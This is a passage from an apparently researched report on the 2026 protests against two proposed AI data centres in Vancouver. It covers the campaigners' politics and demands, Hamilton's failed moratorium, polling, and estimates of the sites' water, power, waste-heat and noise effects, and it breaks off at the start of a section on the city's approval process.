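The meeting at the Russian Hall on 8 July gave the same impression. The audience included neighbours of the proposed sites and people worried about AI in their jobs or schools. Carson told them that people "across the political spectrum" saw AI as "a threat to our very humanity", and Pedreira spoke next. But Phan Nay noticed red-and-white posters for Allen's mayoral campaign on the walls. He did not report who had booked the hall, and the meeting may have been one of COPE's town halls.

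COPE was open about its political interest. After council postponed the public hearing in July, Yi-Kieran told The Martlet that the best outcome was for the data centres to become an election issue, adding, "We can mobilize on it."

The order of events, however, suggests that COPE joined a movement others had started. LaRocque and Easton began with posters and an Instagram account, and Barrett's petition was online a day after the announcement. Phan Nay likewise said that COPE had organised itself around a growing public mood. None of the reports on the marches says that COPE paid for them or that the group's organisers belonged to the party, though the reports do not discuss the group's finances.

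Haché told Daily Hive in July that supporters held a "remarkable diversity of political and social views" and that the group had received almost no negative feedback. Organisers have a reason to say this, but some evidence supports it. Hyslop reported that by August TEAM for a Livable Vancouver, a rival of COPE in the election, also backed a municipal moratorium. The speakers advertised for the July rally came from a parents' group and the animation guild, and none of those named was a candidate. In August, LaRocque said the group was asking every candidate for their position on AI.

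In their published replies, the project's defenders did not criticise the group for its party links. Telus addressed the environment and national security. Taleeb Noormohamed, a Vancouver member of Parliament who assists the federal AI minister, argued that Canadian businesses and researchers needed the computing power. Kris Krüg, who runs a technology industry network called the BC + AI Ecosystem Association, did not oppose the data centres but thought their opponents had valid concerns. He attributed the backlash to people wanting a say in what happened in their communities.

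The group did want to affect the election. Haché said that the July rally was meant to show "a concrete electoral risk to politicians who refuse to commit" to a pause on hyperscale data centres. A group can press every party to commit and remain independent, but the pressure helps parties that have already agreed, and COPE had agreed early. No AI Vancouver's official schedule for 3 October, two weeks before the vote, set aside an hour before the march for "speeches from municipal candidates", according to Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*. The schedule did not name the candidates or their parties.

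## What did the protesters want, and what were their reasons?

The organizers of the June march opposed both proposed Vancouver data centres. Some wanted governments to stop the projects permanently, while others wanted a pause until there were new rules under which data centres could go ahead.

### The demands

The Change.org petition, *STOP the Vancouver AI Data Centre from being built*, asks the city and the province to stop the project. Council could do part of this by refusing the rezoning that the Mount Pleasant site needs, and the province could limit the electricity supplied to either site. Neither step would prevent a developer from trying again in another city.

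LaRocque went further in May, when he told CBC News that Canada should have no data centres, according to iPhone in Canada's *New Telus AI Data Centres Are Sparking Protests in Vancouver* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out the ordinary data centres that store Canadians' records as well as those for AI. Only the federal government could attempt a national ban, not Vancouver or British Columbia, but its AI strategy promises support for at least 850 MW of new data centres by 2030, as Phan Nay reported.

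No AI Vancouver's public demands were narrower. In June, Daily Hive described the group's goal as halting construction of both data centres, and in July Haché asked politicians to commit to a pause on hyperscale ones. The group may have settled on a pause because a council candidate can realistically promise one. Under the Council of Canadians' 50 MW threshold for hyperscale, however, a pause would cover the downtown building but not the one in Mount Pleasant, which Phan Nay put at 26 MW and city staff put at up to 40 MW.

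COPE wanted a pause on all data centre construction in the city. Yi-Kieran told Phan Nay that the pause should last until every level of government had rules protecting the environment, data privacy, jobs, and residents' heating and water bills. Council could impose the pause, but it doesn't write privacy or employment law, so the pause would continue indefinitely if Ottawa or the province did nothing.

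City councillor Lucy Maloney, of the OneCity party, proposed a motion in July to pause consideration of large new AI data centres while the city developed a way to assess their risks. Council could have both started and ended this pause itself, but it voted the motion down. In *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, Maloney (2026) describes hyperscale data centres as "specifically designed to support Artificial Intelligence" and gives no megawatt threshold in that description, so her pause could have covered both sites.

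| Who | Demand | Who could deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Change.org petition | Stop the Vancouver project | City council and the province |
| LaRocque, in May | No data centres anywhere in Canada | Federal and provincial governments |
| No AI Vancouver, in July | A pause on hyperscale data centres | City council, within Vancouver |
| COPE | A city-wide moratorium until all levels of government have rules | Council for the pause, all three levels for the rules |
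| B.C. Greens | A moratorium until governments understand and regulate the risks | The province |
| Maloney | A pause on considering large AI data centres until the city has a framework | City council |

### How a moratorium works, and what happened in Hamilton

Campaigners in Vancouver often pointed to Hamilton, Ontario. Hamilton's council had only agreed to prepare a moratorium when Phan Nay's article of 10 July counted it as a policy that had "already passed". The council voted the measure down five days later.

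Hamilton's industrial zoning permits data centres, so a developer there may not need council to change anything before building. To stop new projects, council has to suspend that permission, which it can do with an interim control bylaw under section 38 of Ontario's Planning Act. The Public Record's *Where Hamilton's 16 council members stand on the data centre* (2026) explains that such a bylaw prohibits specified uses of land or buildings in all or part of a municipality for up to a year. Council can extend it into a second year, and is supposed to use the time to study the issue and rewrite its rules.

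Councillor Nrinder Nann, who sponsored the pause, objected that the closest category in that zoning, "data processing establishment", was defined 15 years ago for storing archives, not for AI computing. On 24 June, council voted 15–1 to advance the bylaw. It also voted 14–2 against exempting smaller data centres that support research, according to CP24's *Hamilton data centre pause survives first council vote, exemption rejected* (2026). McMaster Innovation Park and its partner s2e Technologies, which wanted to build such a centre, had drafted the exemption.

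On 15 July, council met its lawyers behind closed doors for more than two and a half hours and then defeated the bylaw 10–6. Nine members who had supported it in June voted against it. The city solicitor made public one part of the legal advice, that provincial law would exempt McMaster University's project whatever council decided. The Public Record's *Hamilton city council votes today on AI data centre bylaw* (2026) reports that Tammy Hwang opposed hyperscale data centres but voted no because of the legal advice, and that Mike Spadafora said the bylaw could face a court challenge and might only drive investors away. Nann and Cameron Kroetsch had heard the same advice and still voted yes. Most of the advice remains confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the legal risk was.

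Hamilton therefore never adopted a pause. "It just means that an application can come forward tomorrow," Nann said in Water Canada's *Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*. City staff kept studying the issue, with a first report due in the third quarter of 2026 and an implementation plan in early 2027. By August, they were also preparing comments for a provincial consultation on data centres, according to the City of Hamilton (2026).

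A dispute over Slate Asset Management's project in the same city shows why Nann wanted new rules first. A municipal committee received more than 1,200 letters against dividing the land for the project. One member moved to refuse the application because of the public response, while acknowledging that it met every test. The committee refused it, and Slate appealed to the Ontario Land Tribunal, as The Public Record's *Horwath calls special council meeting to hear from AI data centre proponents* (2026) reported. A council that dislikes a project has a weaker case on appeal if its own rules allow the project.

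Two other Ontario municipalities adopted pauses, so such bylaws are possible even there, despite Hamilton's defeat. The Town of Oakville's *Oakville Council approves Interim Control By-law to support further study* (2026) announced one after staff sent council a memo on 10 August, and stressed that it was not a permanent ban. The City of Mississauga's *Mississauga approves temporary pause for large-scale data centre development* (2026) announced another in September.

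Vancouver could not have copied the bylaw directly because Ontario's Planning Act does not apply in British Columbia. It also had less need for such a bylaw in Mount Pleasant, where the zoning did not allow a data centre and council could keep one on hold by not deciding whether to change the zoning.

### Copyright and creative jobs

In its release before the June march, No AI Vancouver began by blaming the spread of AI on the "blatant theft and distribution of countless copyrighted works", which it said had harmed thousands of Canadian artists, writers and film-makers. Developers train generative models on huge collections of text, images and video, often without asking or paying the people who made them. The group calls this theft, but whether it breaks the law is for courts and legislatures to decide.

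Stopping the two data centres would do little for those artists. The models that worry them already exist and run on computers elsewhere, and a company that could not rent GPUs in Vancouver could rent them in another city. A rezoning decision only determines how land is used, but copyright law and licensing agreements can address the copying.

The argument is stronger when applied to new models. Telus advertised training as one use of its cluster, so a customer could have used the Vancouver sites to train a model on work copied without permission. A government that supported the project could have required customers to license their training data. A pause would have given artists time to press for that requirement, but Yi-Kieran did not include copyright among the protections needed to end COPE's moratorium.

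Noormohamed, the Vancouver MP, mentioned intellectual property when he defended the projects, saying he wanted the computing power in Canada "so that Canadian researchers can ensure that their IP is protected." His argument concerns researchers who would use the data centres and does not address artists whose work others have already copied.

The argument about animation and film jobs has a similar weakness. Animators reasonably fear that studios will use AI to do some of their work, but blocking data centres in Vancouver would not prevent this, since studios there can use AI tools that run in Oregon or Quebec. The contract protections that Vancouver animators have negotiated are more useful because they bind employers directly.

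Pedreira, the animation guild's president, told the July meeting that "the united power of workers" would stop AI. The data centres gave the union a visible target and a way to find allies. CP24 reported that many Hamilton residents similarly saw data centres as a proxy for wider criticism of AI. Wider criticism of AI is a legitimate reason to protest, but it weakens the technical case against these particular buildings.

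Job worries are common well beyond the creative industries. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) found that 45 percent of Canadians expected AI to reduce the number of jobs significantly over the next decade, 41 percent expected a mixture of losses and gains, and 3 percent expected a significant increase. The institute also described a leaked draft of the federal AI strategy, which aimed to create up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work opportunities for young people and to support up to 250,000 more jobs through AI adoption. The draft did not estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate.

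### Consultation

"No one in our communities asked for these data centres," Yi-Kieran said in September, when COPE presented its AI platform (Jäger, 2026, in *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres*). What's On Queer BC's notice for the June march, *Say 'No' to AI Data Centres in Vancouver*, alleged under the heading "Inked in Secret" that such projects often avoid municipal hearings, and that residents learn of them only after officials have signed the permits and workers have cleared the land.

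That was not true in Mount Pleasant. When people marched, council had not decided on the rezoning, the city was taking public comments, and the federal memorandum was non-binding. The notice's claim about hearings had more support. City staff advised that the law did not require a hearing for this site because the proposal fitted the city's official development plan. They recommended holding one anyway because so many people had written in, Phan Nay reported.

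Krüg, of the BC + AI Ecosystem Association, argued for consultation but did not oppose the data centres. He uses AI in his own creative work and thinks Canada needs more computing capacity. He told Phan Nay that AI had become "heavy industry" because it relies on public water, electricity and land, and that the public therefore deserved "a real chance to bargain, not just a comment box". He thinks consultation is only for show if it cannot change or stop a project.

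Krüg also called the backlash "an anti-blank-cheque story". Ottawa had committed no money, so his complaint fits the politics better than the finances. A federal minister, a provincial minister and the mayor all appeared with Telus's chief executive before council had considered the rezoning, and a resident could easily conclude that they had already made up their minds. The city replied that it followed its standard process, which does not address that impression.

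### Land and permanent jobs

The notice for the march also objected to filling central land near public transit with "rows of computers" during a housing crisis. Sarah Foot, a Mount Pleasant resident, said in the organisers' release that the neighbourhood's resources should contribute to the community, "not extract profit from it."

The housing complaint has some basis downtown, where Westbank planned a residential tower above a smaller data centre and then dropped the homes. It is weaker in Mount Pleasant, where the data centre would replace offices. Refusing either project would not by itself produce housing, because the owner would still have to propose and finance it.

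The number of jobs is a better objection. The promoters expected 525 permanent jobs across the three sites, which have 692,000 to 740,000 square feet of floor space, depending on the figure used for Mount Pleasant. That is about one job for every 1,300 to 1,400 square feet. Offices commonly allow a few hundred square feet or less per worker, so a full office building of the same size would employ several times as many people. But Westbank had turned away from downtown offices after demand fell, and an empty building would employ almost nobody. The comparison depends on whether tenants would return, and no published estimate for these sites resolves that.

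Westbank called the Mount Pleasant project "a case of adaptive reuse", according to Daily Hive. Neither this description nor the plan to heat nearby buildings addresses the objection that few people would work there.

### Would the data centres be sovereign?

In a media release quoted by Daily Hive, Telus promised "100% Canadian controlled infrastructure" and "zero foreign dependency". The second promise was an exaggeration, because Telus would still have depended on Nvidia for its chips.

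Foreign chips create a supply risk, because the United States could restrict exports or Nvidia could favour other buyers, and Canada has no equivalent product. The chips do not in themselves give foreigners access to the data. Control over data depends more on who runs the computers and who rents them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can demand data from companies within their jurisdiction even if it is stored abroad. A Canadian operator offers some protection against this, but less if the customer is an American company, which could still receive an order for data that it controls.

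Telus's promise covered ownership and operation but did not reserve capacity for Canadian customers. Governments can require that capacity be reserved. In Hamilton, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit, was seeking money for a supercomputer, and federal rules would give the public sector 60 percent of its capacity, according to CP24's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026). Ottawa could have asked Telus to guarantee a share for universities or hospitals, but Ottawa and Telus had not settled any terms.

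Some protesters overstated the foreign connection. The Change.org petition accuses "tech-billionaires in other countries" of taking money out of the province, yet Telus and Westbank are both based in Vancouver. The claim is fairer if it refers to the money that would go to Nvidia.

Kieran McConnell, president of Creative Energy, argued that North America would see an "explosion" of data centres in any case, and that Canadians should keep control of them and build them to a high standard. He had an interest in the project, since Westbank owns part of his company. His argument also depended on a Canadian operator, and Telus, the only one named, left the project. Until Westbank names its new partner, the public cannot know whether the data centres would be under Canadian control.

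### How many residents agreed with the protesters?

Polls in 2026 found much more opposition to a data centre close to home than to data centres in general. The earliest of the three polls below is by Abacus Data (reported in Reevely and Hemmadi, 2026), and the latest is Leger's *AI Data Centres* (2026).

| Poll | Location in the question | Support | Oppose | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
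| Abacus Data, Canada, published 24 March | Own community | 16% | 34% | 39% said it depended |
| Angus Reid Institute, Canada, 7–11 May | Within a few blocks of home | 15% | 68% | 17% unsure |
| Angus Reid Institute, B.C., 7–11 May | Within a few blocks of home | 18% | 71% | 11% unsure |
| Leger, Canada, 10–13 July | Own province | 44% | 42% | 14% unsure or no answer |
| Leger, B.C., 10–13 July | Own province | 37% | 49% | 14% unsure or no answer |

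An Angus Reid survey found that 71 percent of the British Columbians it questioned were against having a large AI data centre nearby. The survey ended on the day Telus announced the Vancouver projects, so this opposition predated the local campaign. The provincial sample was only 225 people, but the majority is too large to be a sampling accident.

Leger's result for the province is less certain. It questioned 151 people in British Columbia, and in a sample that small, a 12-point lead for opponents could be due to chance. Its national figures help explain the young crowds at the marches. Fifty percent of Canadians aged 18 to 34 opposed data centres in their province, compared with 36 percent of those aged 55 and over.

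Neither the Angus Reid nor the Leger survey included questions about the two Vancouver projects or a moratorium, and neither report has figures for the city. The closest evidence on policy comes from a Leger question about electricity. In British Columbia, 58 percent said governments or utilities should supply AI data centres with power, and most of them attached a condition, such as making the companies pay the full cost or using only low-emission power. More people favoured supply with conditions than said the companies should have no access to public electricity for this purpose (37 percent).

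## How much water and power would the data centres use, and how much heat and noise would they make?

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Its water use, its noise and its effect on the surrounding streets depend largely on how the operator gets rid of that heat. Telus published a few environmental figures for the Vancouver sites in May 2026, and protesters disputed them or responded with their own. Several claims on both sides can be checked against data from the regional water supplier and the heating utilities.

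### How cooling works

A GPU calculates by switching billions of tiny circuits on and off. Each switch pushes a little electric charge through material that resists it, and the resistance warms the chip. The data that leave the building carry almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat that has to be removed. A data centre drawing 26 MW gives off about 26 MW of heat.

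Many data centres remove this heat by evaporation. Water absorbs the heat, flows to a cooling tower and partly evaporates in a stream of outside air. This takes little electricity because evaporation absorbs a lot of heat, but the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres of water.

Telus planned closed-loop, direct-to-chip cooling, according to BetaKit. Pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid absorbs the chips' heat, passes it on through a heat exchanger and returns to the plates. The operator fills the loop once and then only tops it up.

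The closed loop carries heat away from the chips, but the operator still needs a way to remove it from the building. This can be a heating network that can use the heat, an evaporative tower, or dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. A building with a closed loop inside can therefore still evaporate water on its roof. Telus told Phan Nay that its system would absorb heat without letting water evaporate, but the company did not publish a design for the outdoor equipment.

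Cooling a data centre with less water can take more electricity. A dry cooler cannot cool anything below the temperature of the outside air, so on hot days the operator may have to run the fans harder or switch on refrigeration compressors. The New Orleans City Planning Commission's *Preliminary Staff Report on Data Center Guidelines* (2026) notes that large data centres may choose water cooling to save energy, which puts pressure on the municipal water supply.

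Telus said its system would use 80 percent less energy for cooling than a traditional data centre's. That is possible because liquid cooling can work at high temperatures. The liquid leaves the computers at about 60 °C, according to Bartlet's *Waste Heat Recovery and Utilization Potential from Data Centres in Alberta*. Vancouver's air is far cooler than that even in a heat wave, so the system would seldom need compressors. But Daily Hive linked the saving at the downtown site to the plan to pump heat into the steam plant below. Whenever the plant could not take the heat, fans would have to remove it, which would reduce the saving.

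After the May march, Telus made the larger claim that the data centres would be 80 percent more energy-efficient overall, Daily Hive reported. Its own cooling figure does not support this. Corporate Knights' *Companies are finding creative ways to use heat from data centres* (2026) puts cooling at 38 to 40 percent of a data centre's energy use, so cutting cooling energy by 80 percent would save 30 to 32 percent of the total. LaRocque also got a figure wrong in the same article, saying Telus was promising 90 percent less energy when the company's 90 percent referred to water.

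### How much water?

Telus said the data centres would save about 300 million litres of water a year at full scale. If that is 90 percent of what a traditional data centre would use, a traditional one would use about 333 million litres a year and the Vancouver sites would still use about 33 million, or 91,000 litres a day.

Metro Vancouver, the regional body that supplies drinking water to more than three million people, says the region uses an average of one billion litres a day and 1.5 billion in summer. The data centres would add about 91,000 litres a day, or 0.009 percent of the average. Regional demand is roughly 330 litres per resident per day, including water for businesses, so the data centres would use about as much as 275 people, or 90 to 140 homes with two or three people each.

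Some protesters' figures were lower than the 91,000 litres a day that Telus's numbers imply. LaRocque estimated 1,400 litres a day by assuming that each of 60,000 GPUs would answer one AI prompt a day. He allowed about 23 millilitres per prompt, which is within the range given by a 2023 study that Phan Nay cited (500 millilitres for 10 to 50 queries), but a GPU in commercial use would answer far more than one prompt a day. The Change.org petition's figure of 55,000 to 70,000 litres a day is much closer to the one based on Telus's numbers.

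Other opponents quoted figures for a different kind of data centre. Daily Hive cited the American environmental law organisation Earthjustice, which says data centres need one to five million US gallons of water a day, or about 4 to 19 million litres. Removing all the heat from the two Vancouver sites by evaporation would take about 4.5 million litres a day at 126 MW, so Earthjustice's range is believable for large data centres with evaporative cooling, but it is at least 40 times the water use Telus was promising.

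However, Telus has not explained how it arrived at 333 million litres a year for a traditional data centre. Removing all that heat by evaporating water for a whole year would take about 1.7 billion litres, five times as much. Telus may have assumed a lower average load, or a traditional building cooled by outside air for much of the year. If the 90 percent saving applied to the higher total, the sites would use 170 million litres a year instead of 33 million. That would still be less than 0.05 percent of regional demand.

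On any of these estimates, the strain on the water supply would not harm the whole city, though Sarah Foot of Mount Pleasant feared in the organisers' June release that it "could do damage to Vancouver as a whole." The local pipes also seem adequate. City of Vancouver staff found that the Mount Pleasant site needed no larger water main, based on flows the applicant's engineers submitted in January 2025.

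Developers elsewhere make similar promises. A Meta executive said the company's one-gigawatt data centre in Alberta would use less water a year than a typical golf course there, according to The Canadian Press' *Keeping cool* (2026). A gas-fired plant is to power that site, so low water use is a poor measure of a data centre's total environmental effect.

### The 2026 water restrictions

Metro Vancouver banned lawn watering in May under Stage 2 water restrictions and moved to Stage 3 on 8 June. Stage 3 also banned using sprinklers and soaker hoses on other plants, filling pools and hot tubs at home, and most car washing outside commercial car washes. Residents could still water vegetable gardens.

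The main cause was work on the Stanley Park Water Supply Tunnel. It had kept the First Narrows Crossing, a pipe that carries water from the Capilano and Seymour reservoirs, out of service since the previous autumn, Global News reported. Without the pipe, high demand could lower the water pressure that firefighters need, so Metro Vancouver wanted to keep regional use below 1.4 billion litres a day, a level the region regularly exceeds in June. Metro Vancouver expected the pipe to be back in service around the end of July.

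The mountain snowpack was about half its normal size for the time of year when the City of Vancouver explained the Stage 2 rules, and by 1 June it was below 15 percent of the historical average. Melting snow refills the reservoirs in early summer, so they were likely to fall sooner than usual. But they were still at typical levels when Stage 3 began, and Councillor Orr was exaggerating when he told Vancity Lookout that Metro Vancouver was "running out of drinking water."

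Neither data centre was due to open before the end of 2026, so the restrictions are relevant mainly as an example of what can happen in future dry years.

COPE's Yi-Kieran had a better argument. They said that even if Telus's figures were right, it was unfair for one user to take 33 million litres while residents were under restrictions (Phan Nay). Stage 3 put similar limits on business properties, but Metro Vancouver's announcement did not mention industrial cooling. A household would have had to stop watering its lawn while a data centre drew water as usual. That amount would make almost no difference to the reservoirs, but people can reasonably object to the unequal treatment.

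Telus's plan to use recycled water from BC Place could partly meet this objection, because the restrictions do not cover recycled water or rainwater. But the stadium is across False Creek from the Mount Pleasant building, which would need some other source. Telus did not say how much water the stadium could provide, or whether it would be rain from the roof or water the stadium had already used. BetaKit reported that the company was also looking at using rainwater more generally. This would require large storage tanks, because Vancouver gets little rain in the months when restrictions usually apply.

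### How much electricity?

The annual figures below assume that each data centre runs at its full rated power for all 8,760 hours of the year. The conversion to homes uses the Council of Canadians toolkit's rate of 37,500 homes per 50 MW.

| Site | Power | Electricity per year | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, press figure | 26 MW | 228 GWh | 19,500 |
| Mount Pleasant, city figure | 40 MW | 350 GWh | 30,000 |
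| Downtown | 100 MW | 876 GWh | 75,000 |
| All three sites, including Kamloops | 150 MW | 1,314 GWh | 112,500 |

The toolkit's rate implies that a home uses 11.7 megawatt-hours a year. This is close to the estimate from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute, of about one megawatt-hour a month for a typical home in British Columbia. Phan Nay equated 150 MW with heating 85,000 homes, which would mean more than 15 megawatt-hours a year for each home.

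These totals are upper limits. Telus described its site figures as peak capacity, and a data centre rarely runs at its peak all year. Customers do not rent every chip all the time, chips draw less power between jobs, and operators take equipment out of service for maintenance. Telus also intended to fill the buildings in stages. If the two Vancouver sites averaged 70 percent of their 126 MW peak, for example, they would use about 770 GWh a year instead of 1,100, though BC Hydro would still have to be able to supply the peak.

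The data centres' actual power use may never become public. BC Hydro spokesperson Susie Rieder told Phan Nay that each project's expected energy use was "commercially sensitive." The utility forecasts that the province may need up to 9,700 GWh of additional electricity a year by 2035. At full load, the two Vancouver sites would account for about 11 percent of that, which protesters rightly called a heavy demand for two buildings.

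Telus said that 98 percent of the power would be renewable. That credibly describes the electricity BC Hydro sells, most of which comes from dams, but any other BC Hydro customer could say the same. Entwistle went much further in Telus's release when he spoke of "eliminating the overall carbon footprint." Manufacturing tens of thousands of GPUs and constructing a 10-storey building cause emissions, and Telus published no calculation to show how the heat it recovered would cancel them out.

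### Could the heat warm 150,000 homes?

A district energy system heats many buildings from one plant. Pipes carry the heat to homes, shops and public buildings, where it warms rooms and provides hot water, according to the City of Vancouver's *Inside Southeast False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility*. A nearby data centre can supply such a system if its waste heat is hot enough.

The Mount Pleasant site would supply heat to the city-owned Neighbourhood Energy Utility (NEU), which heats 47 buildings with more than 10,000 residents. City staff wanted to make this a legal condition of the rezoning. The NEU already takes most of its heat from sewage, using heat pumps that deliver more than three units of heat for each unit of electricity, according to the City of Vancouver. Gas boilers help when demand peaks in winter. In the latest year for which Phan Nay had figures, the NEU produced 63,000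 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat, including 41,000 from sewage.

The downtown site would supply Creative Energy, which Westbank partly owns. In *Order G-199-25A* (2025), the provincial utilities regulator, BCUC, accepted a forecast of 1,115,063 thousand pounds of steam for the utility's downtown system in 2025. That is equivalent to about 386,000 MWh of heat, based on a charge that the order lists as both $0.88 per thousand pounds and $2.54 per MWh.

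| Network | Heat it supplies in a year | Heat from the data centre at full load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEU | 63,000 MWh | 228,000 to 350,000 MWh | 3.6 to 5.6 |
| Creative Energy, downtown | About 386,000 MWh | 876,000 MWh | 2.3 |

Telus claimed that the recovered heat would be enough for 150,000 homes, but this overstates how many the project would heat. At 126 MW, the two buildings would release 1.1 million MWh a year, or 7.4 MWh for each of those homes. That is plausible for an apartment's heating and hot water, so Telus probably counted all the heat the buildings could produce. But the two heating networks together supply only 449,000 MWh a year. At the same rate per home, that would heat about 61,000 homes, even if the data centres replaced every other heat source on both networks.

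The low temperature of the heat is another obstacle downtown. Creative Energy distributes steam, which has to be hotter than 100 °C, while the data centre's liquid would leave at around 60 °C. The utility could use this liquid to warm the water going into its boilers, but heating cold water to 60 °C takes only about 8 percent of the energy needed to turn it into steam, or around 30,000 MWh a year. Industrial heat pumps could raise the temperature further, but they would need more electricity. The utility also has two small hot-water networks that could use some of the heat more easily.

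*Creative Energy will transform Vancouver’s energy landscape for decades to come*, an opinion piece by the utility in Daily Hive, says that converting its pipes from steam to hot water would "unlock" waste heat recovery from buildings. Creative Energy later estimated that a full conversion would cost $422 million. BCUC's *Order G-203-25* (2025) recommends against pursuing the conversion for now, partly because of how it might affect customers' rates. The order also records the utility's forecast that total demand will fall by 5 to 12 percent by 2040. The downtown network is therefore unlikely to grow enough to use the heat the data centre would supply.

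The NEU is a better match because it already runs on low-temperature sources and the city wants to expand it. At its present size, it could use at most 18 to 28 percent of the Mount Pleasant site's heat. Replacing the heat the NEU gets from sewage would cut emissions only slightly, since that heat is already low-carbon. The main benefit would come from replacing the other 22,000 MWh, most of which presumably comes from the gas boilers.

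Pacific Centre, a downtown shopping and office complex, already reuses heat that used to go to its cooling towers, sharing it among four buildings. BC Hydro expects this to save about 53,000 gigajoules (14,700 MWh) of energy and up to 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. At the same rate, the two data centres would save roughly 10,000 tonnes a year if they replaced 30,000 MWh of gas heat downtown and 22,000 MWh at the NEU. This is a real benefit, but much smaller than Telus's publicity suggested.

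Resource Works' *Data centres for district energy* (2026), a commentary from an industry advocacy group, argues that opponents have ignored this benefit and points to similar schemes in Scandinavia. It also mentions two data centres on Toronto's Deep Lake Water Cooling System, a weaker precedent because that system exists to cool buildings with lake water, not to heat them.

### Where would the heat go in summer?

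A data centre produces about as much heat in July as in January, but in summer buildings still need hot water and hardly any heating. McConnell, Creative Energy's president, told Phan Nay that in "extreme scenarios" the network might be unable to capture all the heat, and a more conventional cooling system would have to release the rest.

At full load, the data centres would normally produce more heat than the two heating networks could use. The NEU's output averages 7 MW over the year, compared with 26 to 40 MW of heat from the Mount Pleasant site. Creative Energy's downtown system averages 44 MW, compared with 100 MW from the building above it. Even if both networks ran entirely on heat from the data centres, about 59 percent of that heat would have to be released outdoors. The share would be higher in practice because demand is concentrated in winter and the downtown plant's use of steam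 limits how much heat it can accept. McConnell's description would fit the early years better, when a partly filled building in Mount Pleasant might produce only a few megawatts.

Telus told Daily Hive that its buildings would capture waste heat "rather than expelling" it into the atmosphere. This could be largely true on a cold January day in Mount Pleasant but could not be true in August.

The surplus heat also puts Telus's water figure in doubt. An evaporative cooling system would use 33 million litres in about a week if it removed all the heat from both sites at full load. To stay within that amount, the operator would have to send nearly all the surplus heat through dry coolers, which need more fans. Using less water in summer would therefore probably mean more fan noise for neighbours.

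Several residents feared that the data centres would make hot weather worse. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks east of the Mount Pleasant site, told Vancity Lookout that many of her neighbours had no air conditioning and relied on open windows. LaRocque pointed out that the city had stopped distributing "cool kits" of spray bottles, cooling towels and hats for extreme heat.

Cities are already warmer than the land around them because concrete and asphalt absorb sunlight, and The Tyee's *Gaping Maw Feeds AI Mania* (2026) cites research indicating that data centres also warm nearby communities. Converting the Mount Pleasant office building would not replace any trees or soil, so any extra warming would come from the heat the data centre gave off. At 40 MW, that heat would be about 14 times what the midday summer sun delivers to a plot of the same size. Wind would dilute it quickly, and it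 would equal about 4 percent of strong midday sunlight if spread over a square kilometre. However, the heat would continue all night, when people without air conditioning most need their homes to cool down.

It is therefore plausible that the heat would be noticeable next to the building, but not that it would have a large effect across the city. Engineers would need the height, direction and speed of the exhaust air to estimate the change in temperature, and neither Telus nor Westbank published these.

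### Noise and backup power

The main sources of noise outside a data centre are usually its fans, pumps and compressors. Staff noted that the Mount Pleasant plans added mechanical equipment to the roof, with screens to make it less visible. Screens can also block sound if engineers design them to, but staff discussed only their appearance in the report.

Telus told Vancity Lookout that it was designing both sites with soundproofing to prevent noise pollution "to the greatest extent possible" and to comply with the city's noise by-law. The by-law's limits range from 45 to 75 dBA, depending on the type of sound, the zone and the time of day. dBA measures loudness roughly as people hear it, and an increase of 10 usually sounds about twice as loud. A modern dishwasher produces about 45 dBA and a vacuum cleaner 65 to 70, so a site that complies with the by-law could be quiet or loud for someone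 trying to sleep nearby, depending on which limit applies.

Neither Telus's statements nor the city's staff report includes a predicted sound level for the buildings or measurements from a comparable data centre in another city. The applicant for a data centre in Indianapolis made a firmer commitment than Telus did, promising no more than 65 decibels at the property line (City of Indianapolis, 2026). This is also only a promise, but inspectors could check it with a sound meter.

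The same limit in Mount Pleasant would affect neighbours very differently. Outdoors, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A noise of 65 decibels at 10 metres would fall to 41 decibels at 160 metres, quieter than the dishwasher. Cameron might notice little from two blocks away, while people across the street could hear a steady hum. This calculation may underestimate the noise, because hard walls reflect sound, and low-pitched noise travels well and comes in through open windows.

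Mohammad Shahrad, who teaches computer engineering at the University of British Columbia, thought existing city noise might hide some of the sound. "We just don't know," he told Vancity Lookout. Measurements at the two data centres already operating in Mount Pleasant could provide more information, although both are smaller than the proposed one.

Data centres normally keep diesel generators for power failures and test them regularly. Even a few hours of running a month produces loud noise and exhaust containing soot and nitrogen oxides. The Mount Pleasant site would need 14 to 20 generators of a common size, 2 to 3 MW each, to back up its full 40 MW, on a plot of less than 2,800 square metres. The operator might need far fewer, since it can pause some AI training and restart it after a power failure. The published plans do not give the number of generators, their fuel or their location.

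Foot had warned of "chemical and noise pollution" from the site. She did not name any chemicals, but generator exhaust is a reasonable concern, and so are leaks if the cooling liquid contains additives. Without the designs, neither residents nor Telus could show whether these risks were serious or negligible.

The city told Vancity Lookout that developers usually provide details of cooling, backup power, noise and water use at the development permit stage, after a rezoning. Simon Enoch, a senior researcher at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, wanted rules in place before construction. He told the newsletter that large technology companies had not been forthcoming with "actual hard data on water consumption". Telus's withdrawal has made its environmental promises even harder to rely on, because Westbank's new partner could choose different computers and cooling equipment, which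 would change every estimate of water, heat and noise.

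## How did the city's approval process handle the two data centres?

Westbank's two projects were at different stages when people marched in June 2026. In Mount Pleasant, council still had to change the zoning before a data centre could open, and hundreds of residents had written to object. Downtown, council had voted in 2023 to allow data storage, after a hearing where nobody spoke.

### From rezoning to occupancy

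Vancouver's zoning by-law divides the city into districts and lists the uses each one allows. An owner who wants a use not on the list has to apply for a rezoning. City staff publish the application, collect comments and write a report advising council whether to approve it. Council then votes, often after a public hearing.

When council votes in favour of a rezoning, it approves it "in principle" and attaches conditions. The new zoning takes effect only when council later enacts the by-law. According to the City of Vancouver's *Summary and Recommendation* (2026) for the Mount Pleasant site, approval in principle gives the owner no legal rights and does not oblige the city to enact the by-law. The owner then needs further permits.

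| Stage | Who decides | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
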